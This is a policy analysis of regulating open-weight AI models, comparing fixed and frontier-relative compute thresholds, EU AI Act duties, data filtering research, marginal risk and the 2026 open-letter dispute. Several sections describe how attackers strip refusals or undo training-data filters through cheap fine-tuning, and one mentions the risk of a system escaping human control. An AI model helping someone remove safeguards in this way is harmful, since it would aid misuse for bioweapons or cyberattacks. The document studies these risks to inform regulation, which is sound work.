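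Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to recall a model by asking its provider to take it off the market, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. Recalling an open model would remove its official download page and might lead cloud companies to stop offering it. The model would then be harder to find, but people who already had the weights would keep them.

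The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The developer of an open model can answer the monitoring question only for the copies it runs itself.

### One open model under two rules

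The open model in the earlier example of a one-tenth threshold was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both the fixed and relative thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP when it is released. The fixed threshold stays there, while the relative threshold rises above the model's training compute about 14 months later.

Before training starts, both rules cover the model, and the developer can still do everything a law might require. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, arrange outside tests and guard the weights against theft. Guarding the weights makes sense even for a developer that intends to publish them, because the test results may lead it to decide against publishing.

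When the weights are released, both fixed and frontier-relative thresholds still cover the model, and the regulator has its last chance to prevent harm. A law meant to regulate open models effectively therefore has to impose its heaviest duties at or before release. Testers should examine the model as an attacker would use it, after trying to remove its safeguards and improve its skills. The law could also require the developer to offer the model only through its own servers for the first few months, so that misuse comes to light while the developer can still withdraw it. In the EU, the first upload to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market, and the European Commission holds the developer responsible for it, even when another company runs the repository.

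Over the following year, other people fine-tune the model. The original hasn't changed, so both rules still cover it. Its developer can update the documentation, warn users about faults and report serious incidents. The AI Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life. A developer that has released the weights can keep assessing the risks, but it can reduce them only by publishing a better version or making its next model safer.

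If the law compares models with the frontier continuously, the relative rule stops covering the model after 14 months, while the fixed rule still applies. For this model the difference is small, because only the requirements for records, warnings and incident reports lapse. The difference is much larger for new models of the same size. If another company publishes one two years after the first, the relative threshold is by then 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company can upload its model without testing it. The fixed rule would still require tests. The exemption is sensible only if the arrival of stronger models has made the second model less dangerous.

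Open release also makes it harder to correct a threshold that was set too high. Regulators can lower the threshold and demand new safeguards on closed models already in use, but for open models a lower threshold affects only future releases. A threshold set too low is easier to correct, because a developer can still publish weights it has held back. This is a good reason for a wider safety margin before weights are released than before a closed model goes on sale. However, the best open models trail the closed ones by months, and an open model delayed a year for approval may attract few users.

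### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and on hosted services they also filter inputs and outputs. Someone who runs the weights can leave out the filters and can undo the refusals with a short round of fine-tuning. Casper (2025) reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face hosts about 7,000 models fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

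Casper also reports that people who produce sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because these models run offline, where moderation is unlikely. This is one of the clearest harms that open weights have caused so far. Compute thresholds don't address it, because image generators typically take far less compute to train than any threshold for the most advanced models.

Fine-tuning can add abilities too. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Someone with the right data could specialize a model in a harmful task instead. A model's test results at release are therefore a minimum for what its derivatives can do, and under a fixed capability threshold, a model just below the threshold may have derivatives above it within weeks.

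### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer that can't control a model after release can try to release one that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training data for a list of suspicious terms. In the stricter version, they removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In the milder version, they used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

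They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making bioweapons. The filtered models did much worse on those questions but no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier defenses, which developers add after pre-training, tend to fail within a few hundred steps.

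Even thorough filtering cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. None of the defenses they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Ten thousand steps is also less training than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100 in computing time. The attacker would also need a suitable set of documents and some skill in machine learning, which for many people are bigger obstacles than the money.

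Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, ran a similar test on protein language models, which learn the patterns in protein sequences and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some already filter viral proteins out of the training data. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models more. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the damage to the viral predictions came from a single family, the retroviruses, so the filter was much less effective against some other viruses.

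Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, undoing the filter on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that scale alone won't make the attack too expensive for a small group.

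Filtering is still worth doing because it is inexpensive, reduces general ability only slightly, and stops people who would only use the model as published. It probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a model can be good at most things without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, while finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it.

Data filtering also affects the choice of threshold, because a developer has to do it before pre-training and so must know beforehand that the duty applies. With a fixed or frontier-relative compute threshold, the developer can know this in time, but with a threshold based on test results it can't.

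### Who answers for a modified model

Thousands of people may modify an open model, and lawmakers have to decide whether each of them becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it uses a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. California's SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount of compute for the same purpose.

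For the model in the example, a third of the training compute is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $12 million at 2024 prices. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A modifier who exceeds this threshold takes on the duties of a provider, but their documentation only has to cover the modification. If the original model was classified as posing systemic risk, the modified version is too. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold today and says it may change its approach as modifications grow.

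When a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the figure in the example. A developer that keeps its compute secret can thus leave the people who build on its model with a stricter cutoff.

The Commission made the test relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter on people who modify large models. The relative test is a fair measure of the effort that goes into a modification but a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and 300 million were enough to attack the filter. An attacker would therefore need about 1/1,800 of the original compute, which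 is about 600 times less than the amount set by the Commission's test.

So someone who strips the safeguards from a model will almost never become its provider. In principle, the European Commission could still treat them as one, because its basic test is whether the risk has changed significantly, and the one-third compute threshold is only indicative. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes this look unlikely, since it presents meeting that threshold as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider. It also notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

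The Commission justifies its test partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer's own risk assessment should cover small, predictable changes, such as removing refusals. That is sensible, because only the developer can act before the weights are public. If the police can find someone who commits a crime with a modified model, that person can still be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law.

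### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts qualifying developers of open models from some obligations. They don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on their models, and those based outside the EU don't need to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights reveals a lot about the model but very little about the data used to train it.

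To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, and the license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only license doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. Developers may ask for credit and may forbid dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate. They may not charge for access, either directly or by making users buy support, but they may sell optional services.

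A developer loses the whole exemption if its model counts as posing systemic risk. It then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, including the safety duties. If Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro is right, a successor trained with 5% more would exceed the threshold. DeepSeek could then argue that the new model is well behind the most advanced ones. If the Commission agreed, the systemic-risk duties would no longer apply and the model would regain the exemption.

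The exemption therefore reduces paperwork, but not safety duties, for developers whose models are below the threshold or have been found to be behind the frontier. Most of the argument over open weights is about models above the threshold.

### The dispute of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), it had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a closely watched ranking of programming models. A coalition that Fortune (2026) describes as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the open letter eight days later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signing companies by August 2 and read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open models. The fear of such measures had some basis, since the US government had recently used export controls to shut down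 Fable 5 temporarily and, Mowshowitz reports, was considering a ban on Chinese open models.

The letter's signers argue that startups and universities can build on an open model without paying for their own, and that competition among many suppliers keeps prices down. A company that runs a model itself can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its work and avoid depending on a single vendor. Outside researchers can study the model and find its faults. The signers also argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and they warn that a handful of closed models would be single points of failure.

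There is good evidence that customers value the flexibility and lower prices of open-weight models. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered limited flexibility, and Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The benefit to the whole economy is much harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds few studies of open-weight models and relies instead on research on open-source software, which one econometric study projects will contribute about 2.2% to national economies.

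Mowshowitz thinks the comparison between open-weight models and open-source software fails on safety. Anyone can read open-source code, find a mistake and send in a correction. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, and a correction doesn't reach the copies already in use. Any user can also remove the safeguards. Mowshowitz concludes that sufficiently advanced open models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, although some people might still think the benefits are worth the danger.

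The newsletter also questions the signers' motives. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud services, and both gain if the models that run on them are cheap. Their financial interest is a reason to read the letter carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong. The letter is most convincing on independence and privacy, and least convincing where the signers suggest that openness may be safer. Developers can meet much of the need for research by letting selected outsiders examine a model's internals without publishing it. Mowshowitz recommends this for models that would be dangerous to release, but warns that the weights might leak. Developers could also give trusted defenders early access. But no such arrangement gives a hospital a model that it can run on its own machines and that no supplier can take away.

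Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reply, Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo compulsory tests and to be released only once the developer has reduced the risks. He also disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

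A rule like Amodei's applies the same requirements to open and closed models, but meeting them would be harder for an open model. A closed model with a dangerous ability can be sold with filters and monitoring. An open model with the same ability has only the defenses in its weights, and the best of those cost less than $100 to undo in the experiments so far. Above some level of capability, the rule would in practice forbid releasing the weights. Mowshowitz accepts this and argues that no law can both let everyone publish any model they like and prevent catastrophes. The letter's signers object to "premature restrictions" but don't say when restrictions would stop being premature.

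Both sides thus leave open the level at which publication should stop. Mowshowitz accepts that people can disagree about whether to define it absolutely or relative to the closed frontier, and admits that the absolute level has turned out higher than expected. Commentators closer to the middle see little urgency. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that today's Chinese models can't yet do much damage and that a ban would be futile, and recommends preparing for stronger models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses doubt that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but favors waiting for that to become clear over spending political effort on a ban.

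Delaying regulation carries a risk for open models that it doesn't carry for closed ones, because nobody can recall weights released in the meantime. Mowshowitz expects open models to match Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, within a year. If that is right, a legislature that wants to limit publication has less time than most bills take to pass.

### Models published abroad

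Most of the open models in this dispute are Chinese, and several countries now have to decide what to do about weights published abroad. In November 2025, US government testers at CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek V4 had passed it by April 2026 but was still about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

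Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. CAISI and its British counterpart tested it in a joint study, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), using ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was well behind the American leaders and could not manage the hardest levels. It helped with attacks without objecting, so even a casual attacker would not need to remove its safeguards, as a determined one could have done.

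The EU applies its threshold to anyone who places a model on its market, wherever they are based. A Chinese company that uploads weights to a repository available in Europe has the same duties as a French one. If it clearly excludes the EU, those duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product for Europeans, which becomes the provider instead. The first requests for information went to Chinese companies as well, according to Arab 48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site. These rules give the EU someone to hold to account whenever a business sells a product there, but they do little about a person who downloads the weights at home, and a fine has little effect on a laboratory with no European income.

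American lawmakers have so far concentrated on who uses Chinese models. In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their report recommends barring the models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want the United States to build up its own open models.

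According to the chairmen's report, 60% of the tokens that Americans sent in August through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen warn that this figure may be too low because it leaves out companies that run the weights themselves. It also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which raises the open-weight share. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks of using the models and notes that DoorDash, one of the companies in the investigation, already treats everything the models produce as untrusted.

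A general ban would face legal as well as practical problems. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that it could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, since the weights are freely available online. Chan and another analyst prefer purchasing rules for government suppliers and published findings about risks. A writer in Just Security proposes testing every model against the same standards, whether foreign or American, open or closed, but acknowledges that the agency best placed to write those standards can't make them binding.

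Purchasing rules can protect government networks from a faulty or compromised model, but they don't prevent misuse, because procurement law doesn't bind a criminal who wants to use a model for an attack. Amodei similarly argues that banning Chinese models in the United States would not address the risks that most worry Anthropic.

Foreign weights also make a domestic threshold harder to justify. If American law imposes expensive tests on an American open model while an equally capable Chinese one escapes them, some users will switch to the Chinese model and total risk will hardly fall. That is a reason to apply the same duties to everyone who offers a model in the country, as the EU does, or to keep the duties light for open models no stronger than the foreign ones already available.

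Only the government of the country where a developer works can reliably make it test a model before uploading the weights. For most leading open models, that government is China's. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi Jinping urged the audience to encourage open source but also warned about how fast AI is advancing. The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary, and Outlook India reports that Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to China's leading models. If Beijing does this by keeping the weights private, the supply of strong open models could shrink even if no threshold changes in Europe or the United States.

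## Whether a model becomes less dangerous as the frontier advances

Under a frontier-relative threshold, a law stops covering a model once other developers have trained bigger or better ones. But if the model could help someone build a weapon when it was released, it still can, and people who kept a copy can still use it.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a "frontier target" and can watch the largest systems. A government that wants to stop novices from using AI to make bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure has a "fixed-capability target". It has to worry about every model capable enough to help them, however far behind the frontier, and such models get cheaper to build every year. A threshold that follows the frontier therefore suits fixed-capability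 targets badly.

Toner doesn't conclude that governments should try to restrict a fixed AI capability forever, because she expects the controls to become intrusive and ineffective. Similarly, if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The objection therefore shows that relative rules miss some dangerous models, but it doesn't show that a fixed rule could contain them.

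It also treats danger as a property of the model alone, although the harm a model can do depends partly on society's defenses and on what an attacker could do without the model. Both change as AI advances. Supporters of relative rules can argue that the danger falls because society adapts or because attackers soon have equally good tools anyway. They can also accept that the danger remains and argue that regulators should focus on untested models, or on the few they can examine.

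### Stronger models for defenders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens as training gets cheaper. They assume that performance depends on how much a developer spends on compute, and that each year better chips and algorithms increase the performance a given budget buys. They call this increase the performance effect, and it helps the biggest spenders too. A given level of performance also costs less each year, so more people can reach it, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

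Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual each hold their own spending constant. The large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability. The smaller company gets there later and the individual later still, but by then the large company has a much better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that model for defense, for instance to find flaws in software before people with weaker models can exploit them.

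Advances at the frontier make an older model less dangerous only while better performance is useful. Some tasks have a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Later progress has given the best programs almost no advantage on that task. Instructions for making a known virus may also have a ceiling. Once one model's instructions work, better instructions from another model don't protect anyone.

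In cybersecurity, one patch can fix a flaw on millions of computers at almost no cost, so a defender with a stronger model can protect many users at once. But a patch only protects the computers it is installed on, and until then attackers can use it to build attacks. Epoch AI did this with GLM-5.3, building Firefox attacks from patches that users had not yet received. Hospitals and power companies often take far longer to update than browser users do.

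Biological defense is slower at nearly every step. A strong model might suggest a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so heavily that letting such models spread would be an unacceptable risk. The more promising defenses, such as controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, don't require the stronger model and work the same way whichever model the attacker used.

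### The time society needs to adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. To reduce the harm from cyberattacks on a hospital, for example, police can deter attackers, engineers can patch the software and staff can restore records from backups. A model can therefore become less dangerous as society adapts, even if its weights stay the same.

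Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. In cybersecurity, governments could use this time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, get the best models built into defensive software and plan for recovery from large attacks. In biology, they could screen DNA orders, fund antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Short delays to open releases and better forecasts of coming abilities would lengthen the buffer. Toner admits the strategy could fail if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

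The buffer is also shorter than Toner assumed. Toner wrote that a capability often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip. Epoch AI has since measured that lag at 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models of any size usually catch up with the frontier in 4 to 10 months. That may be enough time to patch widely used software, but probably not to build vaccine factories and a disease-monitoring network.

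This difference makes it hard to set a relative threshold that gives defenders the time they need. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a law that covers every model within seven points of the best gives defenders about six months. If they need three years, the law would have to cover every model within 42 points, including even Gemma 2 9B, the small 2024 model that is 38 points behind GPT-5.5. A threshold wide enough for biology covers so many models that the relative rule loses its main advantage.

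A relative threshold also moves when a company trains a larger model, even if society has not adapted by, for example, securing hospital computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint product of Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI, would tie the threshold directly to society's defenses. It weighs a model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which it will run against society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The same model can therefore be above the threshold one year and below it another.

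They recommend an overall judgment rather than a formula. An open release also reaches every country at once, so the defenses that matter may be those of the least prepared countries. Still, their reason for moving a threshold is better than the size of the latest training run, and it is likely to apply to cyberattacks sooner than to biological weapons.

### Models that nobody has tested

A regulator may worry most about abilities that nobody has seen yet. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes an "epistemic" definition for this purpose, based on what regulators know. This definition would cover a model only until regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks.

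US chemicals law already works this way. The Toxic Substances Control Act forbids manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a license. A substance counts as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of substances that companies make or have made in the country.

Distance from the frontier is a rough substitute for such a list, since people usually know more about models that resemble last year's most advanced ones. But a model can fall behind the frontier without anyone having tested it properly, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available. A small specialized model can also have important new abilities. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could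 play a crucial role in developing bioweapons, but a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would not cover them.

Regulators would find it harder to keep a list of models than a list of chemicals. Benzene is the same substance whoever makes it, but anyone can fine-tune a listed open-weight model into something that regulators have never examined. According to *Legal Considerations*, a law would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or a procedure for a regulator to classify each model.

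A more basic problem is that familiar models aren't necessarily safe. If the law covered models only while they were poorly understood, a model could leave its coverage just after regulators confirmed that it could help someone make a virus. The argument from unfamiliarity is strong for dangers that nobody can yet test for reliably, such as a system that escapes human control. Toner, too, excludes that risk from the argument about fixed capabilities. For known cyber and biological threats, unfamiliarity is a reason to test the leading models early, but not to ignore later models with the same abilities.

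### Limited time for examinations

A relative rule keeps the workload manageable for regulators, who have limited staff. A one-tenth threshold would cover perhaps 14 to 16 new models a year. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the few biggest spenders can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, because those companies meet new dangers first. Lessons from these companies also help regulators prepare for the models that follow.

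That is a good reason to choose carefully which models to examine, but distance from the frontier isn't the only way to choose. Suppose an agency has time to examine either the best closed model or an open-weight model eight points behind it, but not both. The open model's developer will publish the weights next week. If both models might help someone make a weapon, the agency should probably examine the open one first, because publication can't be undone. A relative rule with a distance of seven points would exempt the open model.

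A shortage of examiners also does not justify removing every duty. Developers can run standard tests themselves and send in the results, and the agency can then look closely at the models with worrying scores. This is easier in cybersecurity, where computers can run and score many of the tests. In biology, some of the most useful evidence comes from trials in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help, and these are slow and expensive. Examiners' time is therefore scarcest in biology, where missing a dangerous model could do the most harm.

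### What a release adds

A model may add little danger if attackers can already get an equally good one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, analyze this through marginal risk, the extra risk that society faces because of an open model, compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. They estimate it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
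2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. A study might show, for example, that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but not whether the same information is on the web.

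Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low when attackers use open models to search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use open models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with them. They found considerable marginal risk when people use open models to make sexual images of someone without consent, because users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, there were already real victims, and defenses were weak. Image models like these fall far below any compute threshold tied to the frontier.

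The finding on software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance. Both assumptions need checking again after the attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3. For biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. These results are reassuring about the models of that time, but a later model might also help with the practical work.

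Whether a model becomes less dangerous also depends on which models it is compared with. A stronger closed model doesn't make an open release harmless, because the closed model's developer still controls access to it, although Kapoor and colleagues point out that safeguards on closed models fail too. The best open model better indicates what attackers already have, and Larsen used that baseline when he set a threshold just above Llama 2.

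Tse and colleagues would base the requirements for an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive tests and outside audits, one that matches them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need lighter measures. Since open models have trailed by months, most would avoid the strictest requirements, which suits Z.ai as a developer of such models. But the company was more cautious with GLM-5.3 than one might expect from those tiers. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

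### A baseline that rises with each release

Even a sound comparison can go wrong when regulators repeat it. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a key step in making a biological weapon with the best open model available, and that a regulator allows any open release that raises this success rate by no more than three percentage points. Each new model then raises it by the full three points.

| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Allowed by the three-point rule? | Within a fixed limit of 15%? |
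|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 8% | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 11% | 14% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 14% | 17% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 32% | 35% | Yes | No |

After ten releases the success rate is seven times as high, although no single model added more than three percentage points. A fixed limit of 15% would have stopped the fourth release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this kind of build-up to slowly boiling a frog and concludes that companies and regulators need a stable level of tolerable risk before they can rely on marginal comparisons.

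The build-up is harder to stop when competing companies take turns releasing models, because each can truthfully claim that its own model added very little. Measurement error can also hide the increases. If a test is accurate only to within four points, it can't show that any model in the table is more dangerous than the one before it.

The regulator's reasoning is still correct for each release on its own. After the third release, anyone can download a model that gives a 14% success rate, so blocking another with the same abilities would protect almost nobody. A regulator could therefore allow models that don't raise the success rate, and allow those that do only if the rate stays within a fixed limit. Better defenses could then make new increases acceptable. If DNA screening cut the success rate from 14% to 6%, the regulator could allow a model that raised it to 9%. In cybersecurity, patches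 might lower the success rate this way within months. Biological defenses take longer, so small increases are more likely to add up.

### OpenAI's test of its open models

OpenAI asked both an absolute and a relative question before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the absolute question was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the level the company calls High, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The relative question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

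In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions stayed below the High level.

The researchers compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

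The comparison with other open models gave mixed results. On most biology tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. But the altered version averaged three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests, and gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, with or without the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. They had not given the other models the same dangerous training, so the added risk was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

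The results are less comforting in absolute terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimate for human experts. Comparing open models only with each other would not show that all of them were close to expert level. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to High or beyond without any obvious jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

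OpenAI's general safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), partly addresses this problem by measuring how much a model helps novices in biology compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays the same however many capable models other companies publish, so a model can't avoid the High category just because its rivals are equally dangerous.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

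Under the same policy, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability there (Critical is the level above High) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

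Requiring a company to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other. But it allows safeguards to fall to just above those of the least careful developer. If that developer has published its weights, users can remove its safeguards, so almost any protection on a closed model would be stronger.

The condition about overall risk is a marginal-risk test, and it has the same weakness as the three-point rule. OpenAI describes the rival's release as raising the baseline risk. Weaker safeguards on a second model may seem to add little risk to that higher baseline. This is most plausible if the two models have the same abilities and attackers can easily get the rival's model. OpenAI's safeguards still matter if its model is better at even one difficult step in making a weapon.

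Whereas OpenAI's clause loosens safeguards when a rival is careless, Anthropic has adopted some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same safety measures. The company explains in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in 2026, that it can't promise unilaterally and unconditionally to follow the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

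*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, finds that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A law with a fixed capability threshold could relieve some of this pressure, since its duties would apply to every developer in its jurisdiction even if one developer ignored them. A frontier-relative threshold would offer less protection, because it would rise if a careless company released a much stronger model. The law could then stop requiring safeguards on competitors' models even though they were as dangerous as before.

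## Who changes the threshold, and how quickly

A frontier-relative threshold moves automatically, but a legislature or an official has to decide to change a fixed one. Unlike a formula, an official can consider whether a change would make people safer, but may act late, for poor reasons, or not at all. The United States has long experience with fixed thresholds for supercomputers.

### The supercomputer limits

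In the 1990s, US companies needed a license to export computers above a certain speed, because other countries could use them to design weapons. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, records how the limit changed. The dates from July 1999 onward are when the changes were announced.

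| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Exports it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and similar countries |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
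| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

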